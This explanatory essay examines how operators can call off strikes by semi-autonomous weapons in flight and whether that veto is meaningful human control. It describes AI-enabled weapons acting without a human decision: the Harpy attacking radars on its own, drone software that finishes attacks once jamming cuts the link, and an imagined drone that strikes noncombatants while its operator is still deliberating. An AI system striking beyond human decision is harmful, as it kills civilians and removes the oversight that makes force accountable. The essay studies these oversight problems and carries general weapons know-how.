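# Human control over semi-autonomous weapons: calling off a strike in flight

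## How a weapon can be stopped after launch

The US military defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, even if the weapon guides itself to them. Many guided missiles and armed drones fit that description. Some stay connected to their operators in flight through a data link, a radio connection that carries images to the operator and commands to the weapon. An operator who sees a civilian appear in the images can order the weapon to turn away, dive into empty ground or destroy itself. Such an order is a call-off, which soldiers and manufacturers also call an abort or a wave-off.

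The ability to call off a strike in flight matters in the long argument about "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much human involvement the use of force requires. It lets a person change the outcome after launch, sometimes with a better view of the target than anyone had before. Diplomats at the United Nations are still negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons. In November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to draft proposals for rules that may turn out to be optional. The value of a call-off depends first on engineering, which determines which weapons accept such an order, by what means, and up to what moment.

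### One strike, from selection to impact

The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a simple example. It is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, puts its weight at about 2.5 kilograms and its range at about 10 kilometres. A soldier can carry it in a backpack and launch it from a tube.

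The strike begins when someone spots a machine-gun position, perhaps through another drone's camera, and a commander decides that it is a lawful target and that this weapon suits it. Until the munition leaves the tube, the unit can wait, look again or drop the plan, and it needs no special equipment to call off the strike.

From then on, the operator influences the munition through the data link. The munition flies to the area while its camera sends pictures to the operator's screen. The operator looks for the gun position, compares the scene with the briefing and marks the target, and tracking software keeps the mark in place. Once the operator approves the strike, the munition begins its final dive. According to the manufacturer's account that Watts cites, the operator can still call off the strike during the dive if conditions change, for example if a civilian enters the area.

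The last call-off point is the latest moment at which calling off a strike still prevents the harm. The time between that point and impact is the time the command takes to reach the weapon plus the time the weapon takes to shift its point of impact. A weapon that can accelerate sideways at a rate *a* needs roughly √(2*d*/*a*) seconds to miss by a distance *d*. Suppose, in round numbers, that a small munition dives at 50 metres per second, can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, receives commands half a second after they are sent and must miss by 30 metres to be safe. The manoeuvre then takes about 1.7 seconds, so the last call-off point falls about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the munition is some 110 metres from the target. A larger warhead needs a larger miss distance, which moves the point earlier. The operator has to notice the problem and decide before the last call-off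 point, using a picture that is already slightly old.

Many strikes have fewer stages. A soldier with an anti-tank missile that locks on before launch selects a target, approves the strike and fires within moments, and then has no further part in the attack. Flight times also vary, from seconds for a short-range interceptor to hours for the larger loitering munitions.

### The means of call-off

The most direct method is to steer the weapon away from its target. A camera in the weapon's nose sends video to an operator, who flies it by hand or moves an aim point on the screen. To call off the strike, the operator steers it into a field or an embankment. First-person-view drones, the small racing-type drones that both sides use in Ukraine, work this way, as do some larger missiles. Some models are linked to the operator by a trailing optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect.

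An operator can call off a radio-controlled weapon only while the radio link holds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, calls this dependence the critical weakness of today's drones, because electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the operator off. One response is software that completes the attack without the operator. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the Ukraine war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres, which takes about 17 seconds at 30 metres per second. The designer can let the operator break off the attack during this time, but if jamming has cut the link, the software continues the attack and no one can stop it.

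A laser-guided weapon can be called off without a data link to it. An aircraft crew or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target, and a seeker in the bomb or missile homes on the reflected light. Whoever holds the laser can move the spot onto open ground, and the weapon will follow if the spot stays within the seeker's view and the weapon still has the height and speed to reach the new place. Switching the laser off is a poorer choice because the weapon loses its guidance but keeps its momentum, so it may land close to the original target.

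Cruise missiles and some glide bombs fly to stored coordinates. If they carry a receiver, a controller can send them new coordinates during the flight; recent versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile accept these by satellite. To call off a strike, the controller sends the coordinates of a harmless location. If the missile sends back no images, the controller has to learn of a reason to call it off from another source, such as a drone over the target. Fuel and turning ability limit where the missile can be redirected, and the options narrow as it nears the target.

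A loitering munition has wings and a motor, so its operator can order it to break off the dive, climb and go back to circling. Unlike the other methods, this lets the operator keep the weapon. An operator who doubts what the screen shows can call off the attack, look again and strike a few minutes later. A crew that calls off a laser-guided missile loses it. When the munition's battery or fuel runs low, the operator has to send it into a target, into the ground or, with some models, back to a recovery point.

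A crew can stop some anti-air missiles by cutting the radar signal that guides them. These missiles carry a radar receiver but no transmitter, so a radar on the ground or aboard a ship illuminates the aircraft, and the missile homes on the echo. If the crew cuts the illumination, the missile flies on unguided until it destroys itself or falls. This does not work with missiles that carry their own radar transmitter, because they no longer need the outside radar once their seeker has found the aircraft.

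The remaining method is self-destruction on command, in which a coded radio signal sets off the warhead or breaks up the airframe. Test ranges routinely require such a system. Weapons in service have one less often, partly because an enemy who learned the code could use it too. Many missiles also carry a timer that destroys them if they miss, but it works without an operator's command, so it is not a way to call off a strike. Self-destruction still scatters fragments, so over a town the operator may do better to steer the weapon into an open space, if one is within reach.

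### Weapons that nobody can stop

Artillery shells, mortar bombs, unguided rockets and unguided bombs have no receiver and cannot change course on command. After firing or releasing them, the crew cannot change where they land.

A guided weapon cannot necessarily be stopped after launch. The standard American satellite-guided bomb receives its target coordinates from the aircraft before release and steers to them with no link back to the crew. Most fire-and-forget missiles also have no link to the person who fired them. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile locks its infrared seeker onto a vehicle, fires and takes cover. The soldier does not have to stand in the open to guide the missile, but cannot redirect it after firing. Some newer missiles combine a homing seeker with a data link, so they can be called off in flight, but the link adds weight and expense and exposes the missile to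 jamming.

### How US policy defines the categories

None of this engineering corresponds closely to the official categories. The main US rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classify weapons chiefly by who selects the target.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets after activation without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Software may detect and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon, as long as the operator decides what to engage. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets,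 but its design lets an operator end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Of the directive's definitions, only that of the operator-supervised weapon includes the power to stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon need not let anyone call off a strike after launch. The directive's examples include fire-and-forget missiles and homing munitions that lock onto a target after launch. For example, a crew might fire an anti-ship missile at a frigate beyond the horizon. The missile flies towards the frigate's expected position and switches on its seeker near the end of the flight. Under the directive, the missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker can search when it switches on. If a ferry sails into that area after launch, nobody can intervene without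 a data link, but the missile is still classed as semi-autonomous.

Other passages in the directive come nearer to requiring a call-off. Weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else end it or get further input from the operator. Interfaces must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, include the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. But a timer or a boundary in the software could meet the time and area requirement without a human order, and none of these passages can require every missile to have a call-off in flight, because the directive explicitly allows fire-and-forget munitions. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and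 wire-guided ones, so it covers a homing missile that nobody can recall but not a missile that its crew can steer off the target with a laser.

How much review a weapon gets depends on its category. Senior officials generally must approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons with only semi-autonomous modes are exempt from that review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if they engage equipment and not people.

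Public debate mostly uses looser terms. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot strike without a person's approval, "on the loop" when the strike goes ahead unless a person vetoes it, and "out of the loop" when a person can do neither. The same weapon can pass through more than one of these conditions during a single strike. A soldier firing a Javelin is in the loop until launch and out of it afterwards. A Switchblade operator is in the loop until approving the strike, then on the loop for as long as the dive can still be broken off.

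Officials do not use phrases such as "human in the loop" consistently. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the Pentagon's directive neither required a human in the loop nor used the phrase. The 2023 text does not use it either. Yet in 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does appear in targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and it foresees others in which AI would initiate them while humans monitor, with the power to veto actions rather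 than approve them first. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For call-offs, the serious mistake would be to treat "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as the same thing, because many semi-autonomous weapons do not let an operator intervene.

The three definitions given above date from January 2023 and are under revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since changed the definitions.

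Congress may add a firmer rule. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would require systems to allow human supervision and include a method of intervention or termination. If applied to missiles in flight, this requirement would go well beyond the 2023 directive. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

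### The Harpy and later loitering munitions

A long flight does not guarantee anyone a chance to intervene. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles and searches for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches its stored list, it dives on the source without further approval. The crew chooses the area and the class of target, but no operator selects the particular radar, so the Harpy is not semi-autonomous under the directive's test. Its seeker detects only the signal, so it attacks whether or not people are beside the antenna. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that the Harpy often serves as the standard example of an autonomous weapon, but that it remains unclear whether any military has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode.

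Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models of loitering munition, which at least 16 states have acquired between them. Manufacturers of later models typically advertise that an operator must authorise the strike, can monitor the munition over a two-way data link and can abort if conditions change.

These are sales descriptions that outsiders have trouble checking. The catalogue draws on press releases, marketing material, official factsheets and news reports, and Watts concedes that such sources cannot be used to verify an operator's part in authorising any strike. In 2021, for example, a UN panel of experts on Libya described the Turkish Kargu-2 munition as programmed to attack without any data connection to its operator, which the manufacturer disputes. The hardware also does not fix the operator's role. AeroVironment officials have said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission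 "pretty much exists today".

Across the common types of weapon, human selection of the target and the possibility of a call-off vary separately:

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Call-off after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, unguided rocket or unguided bomb | Crew or commander, before firing | None |
| Satellite-guided bomb without a data link | Crew or planner, before release | None |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Operator, before launch | Usually none |
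| Homing missile that locks on after launch | Operator; the seeker then has to find the target | Only with a data link |
| Laser-guided bomb or missile | Operator | Yes, by moving the laser spot |
| Cruise missile with a data link | Planner, before launch | Yes, by sending a new target |
| Video-guided missile or drone | Operator, before or during flight | Yes, while the link works |
| Loitering munition with an operator, such as the Switchblade 300 | Operator, before or during flight | Yes, according to manufacturers |
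| Harpy in autonomous mode | The weapon, within a set area and class of target | None |
| Interceptor that homes on a radar echo | Crew, or the air-defence system in automatic mode | Yes, by cutting the illumination |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode | The weapon | The crew can stop the gun but not rounds already fired |

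## Is the power to stop a strike control over the decision to strike?

The power to call off a strike is a veto, because the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas a strike awaiting approval does not. The operator of a Switchblade 300 first approves a strike and can then call it off. Manufacturers present the veto as a sign that a person controls the strike. Several philosophers, roboticists and campaigners reply that someone who can only object to a strike has not made the decision to strike.

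### The argument that a call-off is control

The simplest argument for treating the power to stop a strike as control over the decision to strike is a comparison with a mortar crew. If a family walks out of a house beside the target after the crew has fired, the decision to fire has become a mistake that the crew can't correct. An operator with a working data link can correct the same mistake until the last call-off point, so the operator's decision isn't final until then.

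Israel Aerospace Industries makes this case for the Harop, a successor to the Harpy that carries a camera. According to company material that Bode and Watts quote, the operator picks a target from the video, and can abort the attack and try again with the same munition. Bode and Watts find four points of operator control in this description: the operator chooses the area where the munition waits, can change its route, inspects the target before authorising the attack, and can call the munition off if the situation on the ground changes. A mortar crew makes comparable decisions about the area and the target before firing, but cannot call off a round in flight.

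Other manufacturers make similar promises. DefendTex, an Australian company whose Drone40 fits a grenade launcher, has said that its weapons "will never be autonomous" and will not attack a target without a person's authorisation and confirmation. STM, which makes the Kargu-2, says that the operator fully performs the munition's missions. Steve Gitlin, AeroVironment's marketing chief, said in 2020 that the operator indicates what the camera should look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there and keeps the target in view. Defenders of these weapons can argue that this improves human control, because an operator who does not have to fly can watch the target and anyone near it more closely.

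Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine performs. They count the Pentagon's rule on ending an engagement or seeking further input as direct control. But American officials prefer the word "judgment", because "control" may suggest that a person must steer the weapon constantly. In a statement quoted in the paper, the US delegation to the UN talks said that an operator who controlled every aspect of a weapon might still exercise little judgment if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended. The delegation added that automation can itself be a way of carrying out human judgment. By that standard, an abort button is little evidence of human judgment unless we know how the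 operator uses it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has set out the most careful version of what a supervisor would need. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) draws on a meeting with robotics experts and on civilian experience with autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars. It deals with supervisory control, in which a machine works by itself while a person watches and can step in. The person needs three things:

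- continuous situational awareness, which means perceiving what is in the scene, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next;
- enough time to intervene;
- a working means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link or a physical switch.

The operator needs all of them at the same moment. If the picture freezes or jamming cuts the link, the others are useless, even if they work perfectly. An operator who sees the danger half a second too late is, like the mortar crew, unable to stop the strike.

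Awareness in this sense includes some knowledge of the future. The ICRC points out that supervisors can judge when to step in only if they can predict what the machine will do, which requires fairly predictable surroundings. Someone watching a munition knows where it is going if a person has aimed it at a particular truck, but not where or when it will dive if it is searching a district for trucks.

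The ICRC calls supervision and the ability to deactivate an absolute minimum for autonomous weapons, but "no panacea". It does not conclude that a weapon meeting these conditions is under effective control. Operators may trust the machine too much or lose track of what it is doing. They may also use it as a "moral buffer", treating it as an authority that bears responsibility in their place. Intervening can itself be dangerous, as when a pilot who has lost track of the situation takes over from an autopilot. Similarly, turning a munition away from one street in a town sends it towards another.

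For these reasons the ICRC would rather keep the choice of target and the decision to attack in human hands and leave functions such as flight to the machine. It calls this shared control and gives armed drones as an example. A semi-autonomous munition with a call-off fits the description. The ICRC wrote the three conditions for people supervising machines that choose their own targets, so the operator of a semi-autonomous munition starts from a better position than they do. For machines that do choose, the ICRC suggests safeguards that would always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before the attack begins.

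### The argument that a veto lets silence count as consent

An operator who can only veto a strike may not intervene because they have looked carefully and are content, or because they are unsure, tired, busy with another screen or cut off by jamming. The strike goes ahead in every case, so the strike alone doesn't show whether anyone judged it to be right. If the weapon instead needed a person's approval to strike, confusion or a broken radio would prevent the strike.

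A person can also approve a strike without really controlling the decision, and this was one of the starting points of the debate about meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats at a UN meeting in April 2016, Roff and Moyes derive the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

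Roff and Moyes wrote the second premise about people who press a button, but it applies even more strongly to people who don't. If approving a strike without understanding it is not control, silently letting one continue without understanding it can hardly be control either, because the operator has not even done anything that someone could later examine.

Roff and Moyes count a capacity for timely intervention among the key elements of human control. The others are predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action, and accountability. The information has to cover the result the user wants, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. Roff and Moyes also want it to be possible to identify people who could have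 intervened but did not, so that someone can hold them to account. On this account, the power to call off a strike contributes to control, but it cannot make up for an operator who does not understand the weapon or the place it is about to hit.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign for limits on such weapons, rejects the short veto outright. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapts a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

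| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Could be acceptable, if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
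| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking is fast and good enough for riding a bicycle. Judging whether a target is legitimate requires deliberate thinking, which is slower, takes attention and memory, and is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. Under pressure people fall back on automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt, favours what they already believe and fills gaps with a plausible story. An operator may see farmers loading muck rakes onto a truck and mistake the rakes for rifles. Automatic thinking also ignores evidence that is missing from the picture, so an operator may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter without looking around for another explanation, such as a wolf hunting the man's goats.

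Sharkey therefore thinks that a short time to veto calls on the wrong kind of thinking. It doesn't make the operator check the target, and it strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sharkey adds that letting a strike go ahead unless someone objects undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. As an example of the danger of a fast veto, he cites the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen.

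Only one of these two objections depends on how short the time is. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a later working paper for the same group, reword level 4 so that software selects and engages targets under the supervision of a person who can override its choices and abort the attack. Their wording includes no time limit. They use the scale in a proposed set of rules for deciding what kind of human control the law should require for each use of a weapon, based on where it operates and how it performs its task. If a supervisor had ten minutes to veto each target, Sharkey's objection about hurried thinking would mostly no longer apply. His objection to the default would remain, because an operator who was still in doubt after ten minutes would have to act to prevent the strike.

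Sharkey's verdict on level 3, where a person must approve a single target suggested by the machine, is harder to defend. He allows a person to choose from a machine's list, given enough time and attention, but does not allow approval of a single target on the same terms. He relies on an experiment with an interface for controlling Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. That is a good reason to distrust quick approvals, but it does not show that someone with half an hour, an independent source of information and the authority to refuse would do worse with one suggested target than with five.

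Sharkey does not object to call-offs themselves. His ideal, level 1, also requires "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack". The commander or operator must be able to notice and react to changes since the planning stage, for example if the target is no longer legitimate. A fire-and-forget missile would not meet this requirement even if its operator had deliberated for an hour before launch.

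### Tracking and tracing

Both sides so far rely on an intuitive idea of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They begin by observing that a person can be "in the loop" and still lack control. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a part that matters more morally, or may have too little information or too few options to use the influence well.

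Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of going outside fails the first test, because they may stay in even when they have a strong reason to go out. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both tests from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines.

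The result is two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it does depends on what would happen if the facts were different. For example, the system should register children at the target if they are there and report none if they are not. The people's reasons for acting should change with the facts, and the system's behaviour should change with their reasons.

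The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the one at the controls when the harm occurs. Drunk drivers may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink.

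Tracking supports the defenders of call-offs when it is applied to a munition in flight. The munition's software may follow a truck perfectly yet be unable to recognise a child. Without a radio link, the strike continues for the reasons that held at launch, whatever happens afterwards. The operator, the radio and the munition together can respond to a child who arrives later.

How well the operator and weapon respond to a child's presence depends on four steps. The camera has to show the child, the operator has to recognise what it shows and decide to stop, and the command has to take effect in time. Suppose that each step succeeds nine times in ten and that the steps are independent. All four then succeed about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so in roughly one case in three the child's presence changes nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system responds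 perfectly and that people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. They do not say what the threshold should be for weapons, and it may well differ between a desert road and a market.

Tracing involves asking what operators know about their power to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. They compare the operator to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot who doesn't check the system, and later finds that it blocks the right manoeuvre, may be responsible for the crash because of that earlier neglect. If the pilot did check but the manufacturer had concealed a fault, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

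For a munition, the check would include finding out when a strike can last be called off and where the link tends to fail. Suppose the engineers know that the link often drops behind tall buildings, but they don't feel answerable for the weapon's use and assume that commanders will allow for the problem. The commanders accept responsibility for each strike but believe that their operators can always abort it. Nobody then both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders in general terms and call the result a responsibility gap. The gap can arise even when a weapon has an abort button and nobody means any harm.

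On their account, people can exercise control by planning before launch, if the planners really understand the weapon. No one has to intervene at the last moment, or even act close to the time of the strike. They also distinguish control from good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions for control, and is therefore to blame.

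### What the evidence on loitering munitions can show

In principle, real weapons could show whether operators who can call off a strike control their strikes. Bode and Watts's catalogue comes closest to a survey. It covers 24 models from manufacturers in ten countries, including eight Israeli models and four American ones. Bode and Watts chose models from established producers and from newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and made sure to include weapons that had been used in combat. They left out weapons held by armed groups, and also Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they had too little information about its automated functions. For each model, they recorded how far automation supports flight and targeting, and what role the manufacturer gives the operator. They added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

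Besides the advertised abort functions, the catalogue records signs of automated navigation in all 24 models and of software that recognises targets or objects in at least eight. In a shorter article on the same research, Bode and Watts report that 14 of the models were meant for use against people and that manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Calling off a strike late might save the most lives in populated areas, where an operator would also have the most to take in.

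Bode and Watts conclude that the sensors and software in some of these weapons potentially make human control over particular targeting decisions "more nominal than meaningful". They reason that a crew may launch a munition to search an area without knowing what it will find, where or when. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the less the crew can know about the surroundings of a strike. When the software proposes a target, the operator may have only moments to judge it and may not know enough to doubt it. One person may also have to watch several munitions. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that a single operator can effectively control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. If three began to dive within the same few seconds, the operator would still have an abort function for each but could hardly attend to all three in time to use it.

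The evidence for this conclusion is limited, as Bode and Watts acknowledge. Governments and companies keep many technical details secret, and companies describe autonomy differently to suit different audiences. STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN panel's report on Libya, but afterwards insisted that the operator performs every mission. The rules of engagement for these weapons are also not public, so soldiers may never use a function that a brochure advertises.

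These limits weaken both sides. The catalogue has no examples of operators successfully using an abort function or failing to use it. The claim that their control is "nominal" is an inference from the design of the weapons and from research on automation in general. It is most persuasive for munitions that search for targets, and less so when a soldier has already found a machine-gun position and launches a munition at it.

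In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) extends the argument to air-defence systems and to software that advises commanders on targets. People still take part, often by authorising individual attacks, but the complexity of the task, the speed and the number of linked systems reduce the quality of their control. Bode is also concerned that when militaries use such systems for years and describe them as being under human control, they gradually establish what governments regard as enough control, without anyone having defended that standard in public. A few seconds to object could come to be accepted as human control.

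### The same strike with two ways of choosing the target

Comparing two versions of one strike makes the dispute clearer. In both, the same munition is over the same farm road, and somebody nearby is firing mortar bombs at a patrol. The munition's dive lasts ten seconds and can't be called off in the last two, so the operator has eight seconds to stop the strike.

In the first version, the operator has watched a pickup truck for six minutes. Two men have lifted a mortar tube out of the back and fired it, and the patrol has confirmed by radio that the bombs are coming from there. The operator marks the truck and approves the strike. Four seconds into the dive, a boy on a bicycle comes round the bend. The operator already knows what the truck is and why it is a target, so the operator only has to judge whether the boy is too close. The operator has four seconds to decide and calls off the strike.

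In the second version, the munition's software scans the road, finds a pickup with a long tube in the back and matches it to a stored description of a mortar vehicle. The munition then alerts the operator and dives. Nobody has looked at this truck before, so the operator has the same eight seconds to decide whether the tube is a mortar or an irrigation pipe, who the two men are, and whether the boy on the bicycle is a reason to call off the strike. If the operator is still undecided by then, the munition strikes.

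*Target profiles* (2020), published by Article 36, the British advocacy group where Moyes is managing partner, has terms for this difference. In the first version, a person has specified where and when force will occur. In the second, people have specified only a "what", a pattern that sensors can match, and the commander does not know in advance where the match will occur. The call-off command is the same in both versions, but in the first it lets the operator respond to changes after the approval, while in the second it is the only human check on whether this truck should be a target.

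An invented example shows how much the call-off adds. Suppose 200 trucks match the description. Of these, 20 are harmless farm vehicles. Another 10 do carry mortars, but a civilian arrives at each during the dive. An operator with six minutes to look rejects 18 of the 20 farm vehicles. An operator watching the dive catches half of whatever problems remain.

| | Operator chose the target | Machine chose the target |
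|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes without a call-off | 12 | 30 |
| Wrongful strikes with a call-off | 6 | 15 |
| Wrongful strikes that the call-off prevents | 6 | 15 |

The call-off prevents more wrongful strikes when the machine chooses, because the machine makes more mistakes that can be caught. Yet even with a call-off, the machine's choices lead to more wrongful strikes than the operator's choices do without one. Different numbers could reverse that last result, for instance if civilians often wandered into the area and farm vehicles seldom looked like mortar carriers. The assumption that a watching operator always catches half the problems is too simple. It probably makes the second version look safer than it is, since recognising a farm vehicle in eight seconds, without having seen it before, is harder than noticing a boy on a bicycle. It may also make the first version look safer than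 it is, because a farm vehicle that fooled the operator for six minutes is likely to keep fooling the operator during the dive.

Defenders of the veto can argue that dismissing it as fake control ignores the 15 strikes it prevents in the second version, and the 15 groups of people who would otherwise be dead or injured. They can also propose changing the default. Because a loitering munition can keep circling, its designers could make it stay in the air until the operator approves the strike. That would meet the ICRC's request for an alert and enough time before the attack begins.

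Critics can accept all of this and still object that requiring an operator's approval before a munition strikes implies that the veto was not enough. The change also moves the weapon only from Sharkey's level 4 to level 3, where operators may approve whatever the software proposes. The 15 prevented strikes count in favour of the veto only in comparison with a machine that nobody can stop. The second version produces nine more wrongful strikes than there would be if an operator chose the target. If a government lets the machine choose because there is a veto, the veto has helped to cause those nine strikes.

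The two sides are closer on the first version than they may appear. Sharkey's objection to level 4 does not apply to it, because a person selected the truck, deliberated and kept a means of aborting. A critic can still say that the operator decided to strike during the six minutes of watching. A soldier with a Javelin who had watched the same truck for the same six minutes would have made the same decision without being able to call off the missile. On this view, the call-off governs how the operator carries out the decision, and the quality of the decision depends on what came before.

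Defenders can reply that a decision to use a stoppable weapon is not complete when the operator approves it. An operator who sees the boy in time and lets the munition continue has made a further decision and will have to answer for it. Roff and Moyes's demand that people be accountable for failing to intervene supports this reply. But holding the operator accountable is fair only if the operator had the awareness, time and means that the ICRC lists.

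Many real weapons fall between the two versions. For example, software may draw a box around a truck, and the operator may tap the box. The weapon is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because the operator decided to engage that truck. Whether the operator chose the target in any fuller sense depends on what happened before the tap. The operator may have watched the truck for six minutes or for two seconds, and a record showing only that they tapped the screen and did not abort would be the same in both cases.

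The two versions also differ in who can answer for a mistake. If the operator chose the truck and the tube turns out to be an irrigation pipe, an investigator can ask what the operator saw during the six minutes and why it seemed convincing. If the machine chose the truck, the operator can say that eight seconds was too little time to tell, and the commander can say that the operator had the power to stop the strike.

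## The view that control is exercised before launch

By the time an operator has eight seconds to judge a pickup truck, other people have already made most of the choices about the strike. They designed and tested the munition, picked the road, described the target to the software and decided that the munition would dive unless told otherwise. Several lawyers, philosophers and military writers argue that people control force mainly through choices like these. If they are right, a call-off is neither necessary for control, because good planning can supply it, nor sufficient, because an operator can't repair bad planning in the last few seconds.

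### The operator who was still deliberating

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point with an imagined strike. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It alerts its operators and requests permission to attack. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die.

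In the scenario, public discussion turns to whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco thinks this is the wrong question, because it leaves out the developers who set limits on the drone's behaviour and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas. Developers decide how a weapon responds to events they did not expect. Planners decide whether to use it in a particular place, and a weapon that would be dangerous in a city may threaten few civilians at sea or in a desert. The operator acts last, and earlier choices affect even the operator's judgment. A screen showing a 95 per cent probability that the target is an enemy may produce a different response from one showing a 5 per cent probability that it isn't.

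Trabucco doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful control, because people can't keep pace with a fast machine and their attention drifts when they watch an idle one. But Trabucco does not place control at any single stage, or claim that the stages together provide it.

The most important fact in the scenario is that someone decided before the flight that the drone could attack if its operator did not reply. The operator could presumably have refused in time, but could not change that rule. The drone had not yet fired, so a refusal would not have called off a strike in flight. However, a munition that dives unless its operator objects works by the same rule.

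### Who decides what in a planned strike

Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from how Western militaries plan ordinary strikes. Her research included targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

In NATO's process, member governments first approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The commander translates the governments' political aims into military tasks. Staff then study how the enemy's systems work, check the intelligence on each possible target, assess whether an attack would be lawful and rank the approved targets by priority. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the civilian harm. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units, which plan and carry out the attacks. Analysts then assess the results. Studying a target system can take many months,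 and Ekelhof suggests that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work.

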